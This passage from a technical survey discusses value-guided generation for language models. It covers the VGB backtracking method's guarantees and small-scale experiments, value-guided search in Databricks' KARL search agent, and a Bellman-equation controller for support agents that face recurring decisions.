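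The main guarantee requires every partial answer's score to be within a fixed factor of the true value and the scores of complete answers to be exact. VGB can then get as close to the target distribution as we like. The number of steps in one run grows roughly as H², and it may take about H runs to get one that ends on a complete answer, so the total grows roughly as H³. A modified walk reduces this to about H².

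A second theorem requires only that the errors be small on average over the partial answers that the target distribution would produce, and it allows errors in the final scores. In return, it guarantees only that VGB gives most of the target's answers a reasonable share of their correct probability, so VGB may not match the whole distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the errors are only known to be small on average over the original language model's own outputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful results.

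They tested VGB on several small problems:

- On the a, b and c strings with a trained verifier, VGB came closer to the target than guided generation, and its advantage grew with length.
- On sequences of balanced brackets, none of the standard methods they compared it with was both more accurate and more varied.
- A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote tests for Python functions. VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, and was about level on two other measures.
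- The same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter e, which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. GPT-4o mini more often judged VGB's text to be coherent than text from a standard method that simply blocks forbidden tokens.

These experiments used short answers and small models, and VGB usually needed more computation. The implementation stopped as soon as it reached a complete answer, a stopping rule the theorems don't cover. In the Python task, VGB's advantage disappeared when the verifier used the language model's internal state at only the last token instead of the average over all tokens so far. Backtracking works only if later scores contain some evidence of an earlier mistake.

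### Value-guided search in an agent

Databricks' *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. The agent can use value-guided search, in which it uses an evaluator to choose among possible steps, each longer than a single token.

The evaluator is a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained to predict, from every token the agent had written, whether the attempt would end in a correct answer. As in AlphaZero, the labels are final outcomes and the loss has no Bellman term, so training encourages consistent scores only indirectly.

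At each step the agent writes two candidates, such as two search queries, and keeps the one the evaluator scores higher. It runs the whole search several times in parallel and chooses the final answer by a vote that gives more weight to attempts with high evaluator scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent must find an entity that matches several clues, accuracy was 70.4% with this procedure and 57.0% without it.

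Much of that gain could come from voting, but the weighted vote beat a simple majority, so the scores added some information. Picking the highest-scoring attempt worked less well than weighted voting, as we would expect if some of the highest scores were overestimates.

The compounding result doesn't carry over directly, because this agent picks the higher-scoring of two steps instead of sampling steps in proportion to their scores. An error that affects both scores equally doesn't change its choice. However, the evaluator learned the success rate of an agent that takes the first step it generates, and searching for the better of two steps should raise that rate. Even perfect scores for the original agent would therefore no longer satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent that searches.

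### Bellman language models

Vatsa and Eiers (2026) more recently proposed solving the Bellman equation outside the language model. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* studies agents that repeatedly face the same few decisions, such as a support agent diagnosing why a customer's phone can't send pictures. The method sorts past conversations into a limited set of states, estimates the probability and cost of each outcome, and computes the best move for every state. A controller then makes those moves without calling the language model, which handles only the remaining turns. Vatsa and Eiers call the combination a Bellman language model.

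On a telephone-support test, this raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 29% to 96% and cut its model calls by 93%. It helped little with fixing bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, where most of the work is writing code and few decisions repeat.

Vatsa and Eiers report that consistency improves, meaning that the agent more often solves the same task on repeated attempts. In one set of tasks, each involving a fault absent from the training data, Qwen3.8-27B alone solved fewer than half of the tasks on all three attempts. With the controller, it solved nearly all of them on all three. This kind of consistency differs from a small Bellman residual. An agent that fails the same task every time is also repeatable, and an evaluator with perfectly consistent scores can guide an agent whose results vary by chance.

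The controller's plan satisfies the Bellman equation for the estimated probabilities and costs, much as the values in a search tree are consistent with each other. The plan can still be wrong if those estimates are wrong or the states leave out something important.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing for disagreement between a score and its lookahead value. In a simulated coding task with known probabilities, they asked a language model to estimate the probabilities and then computed the best decisions from its estimates. Those decisions were as good as decisions based on the true probabilities, and better than those the model made itself.
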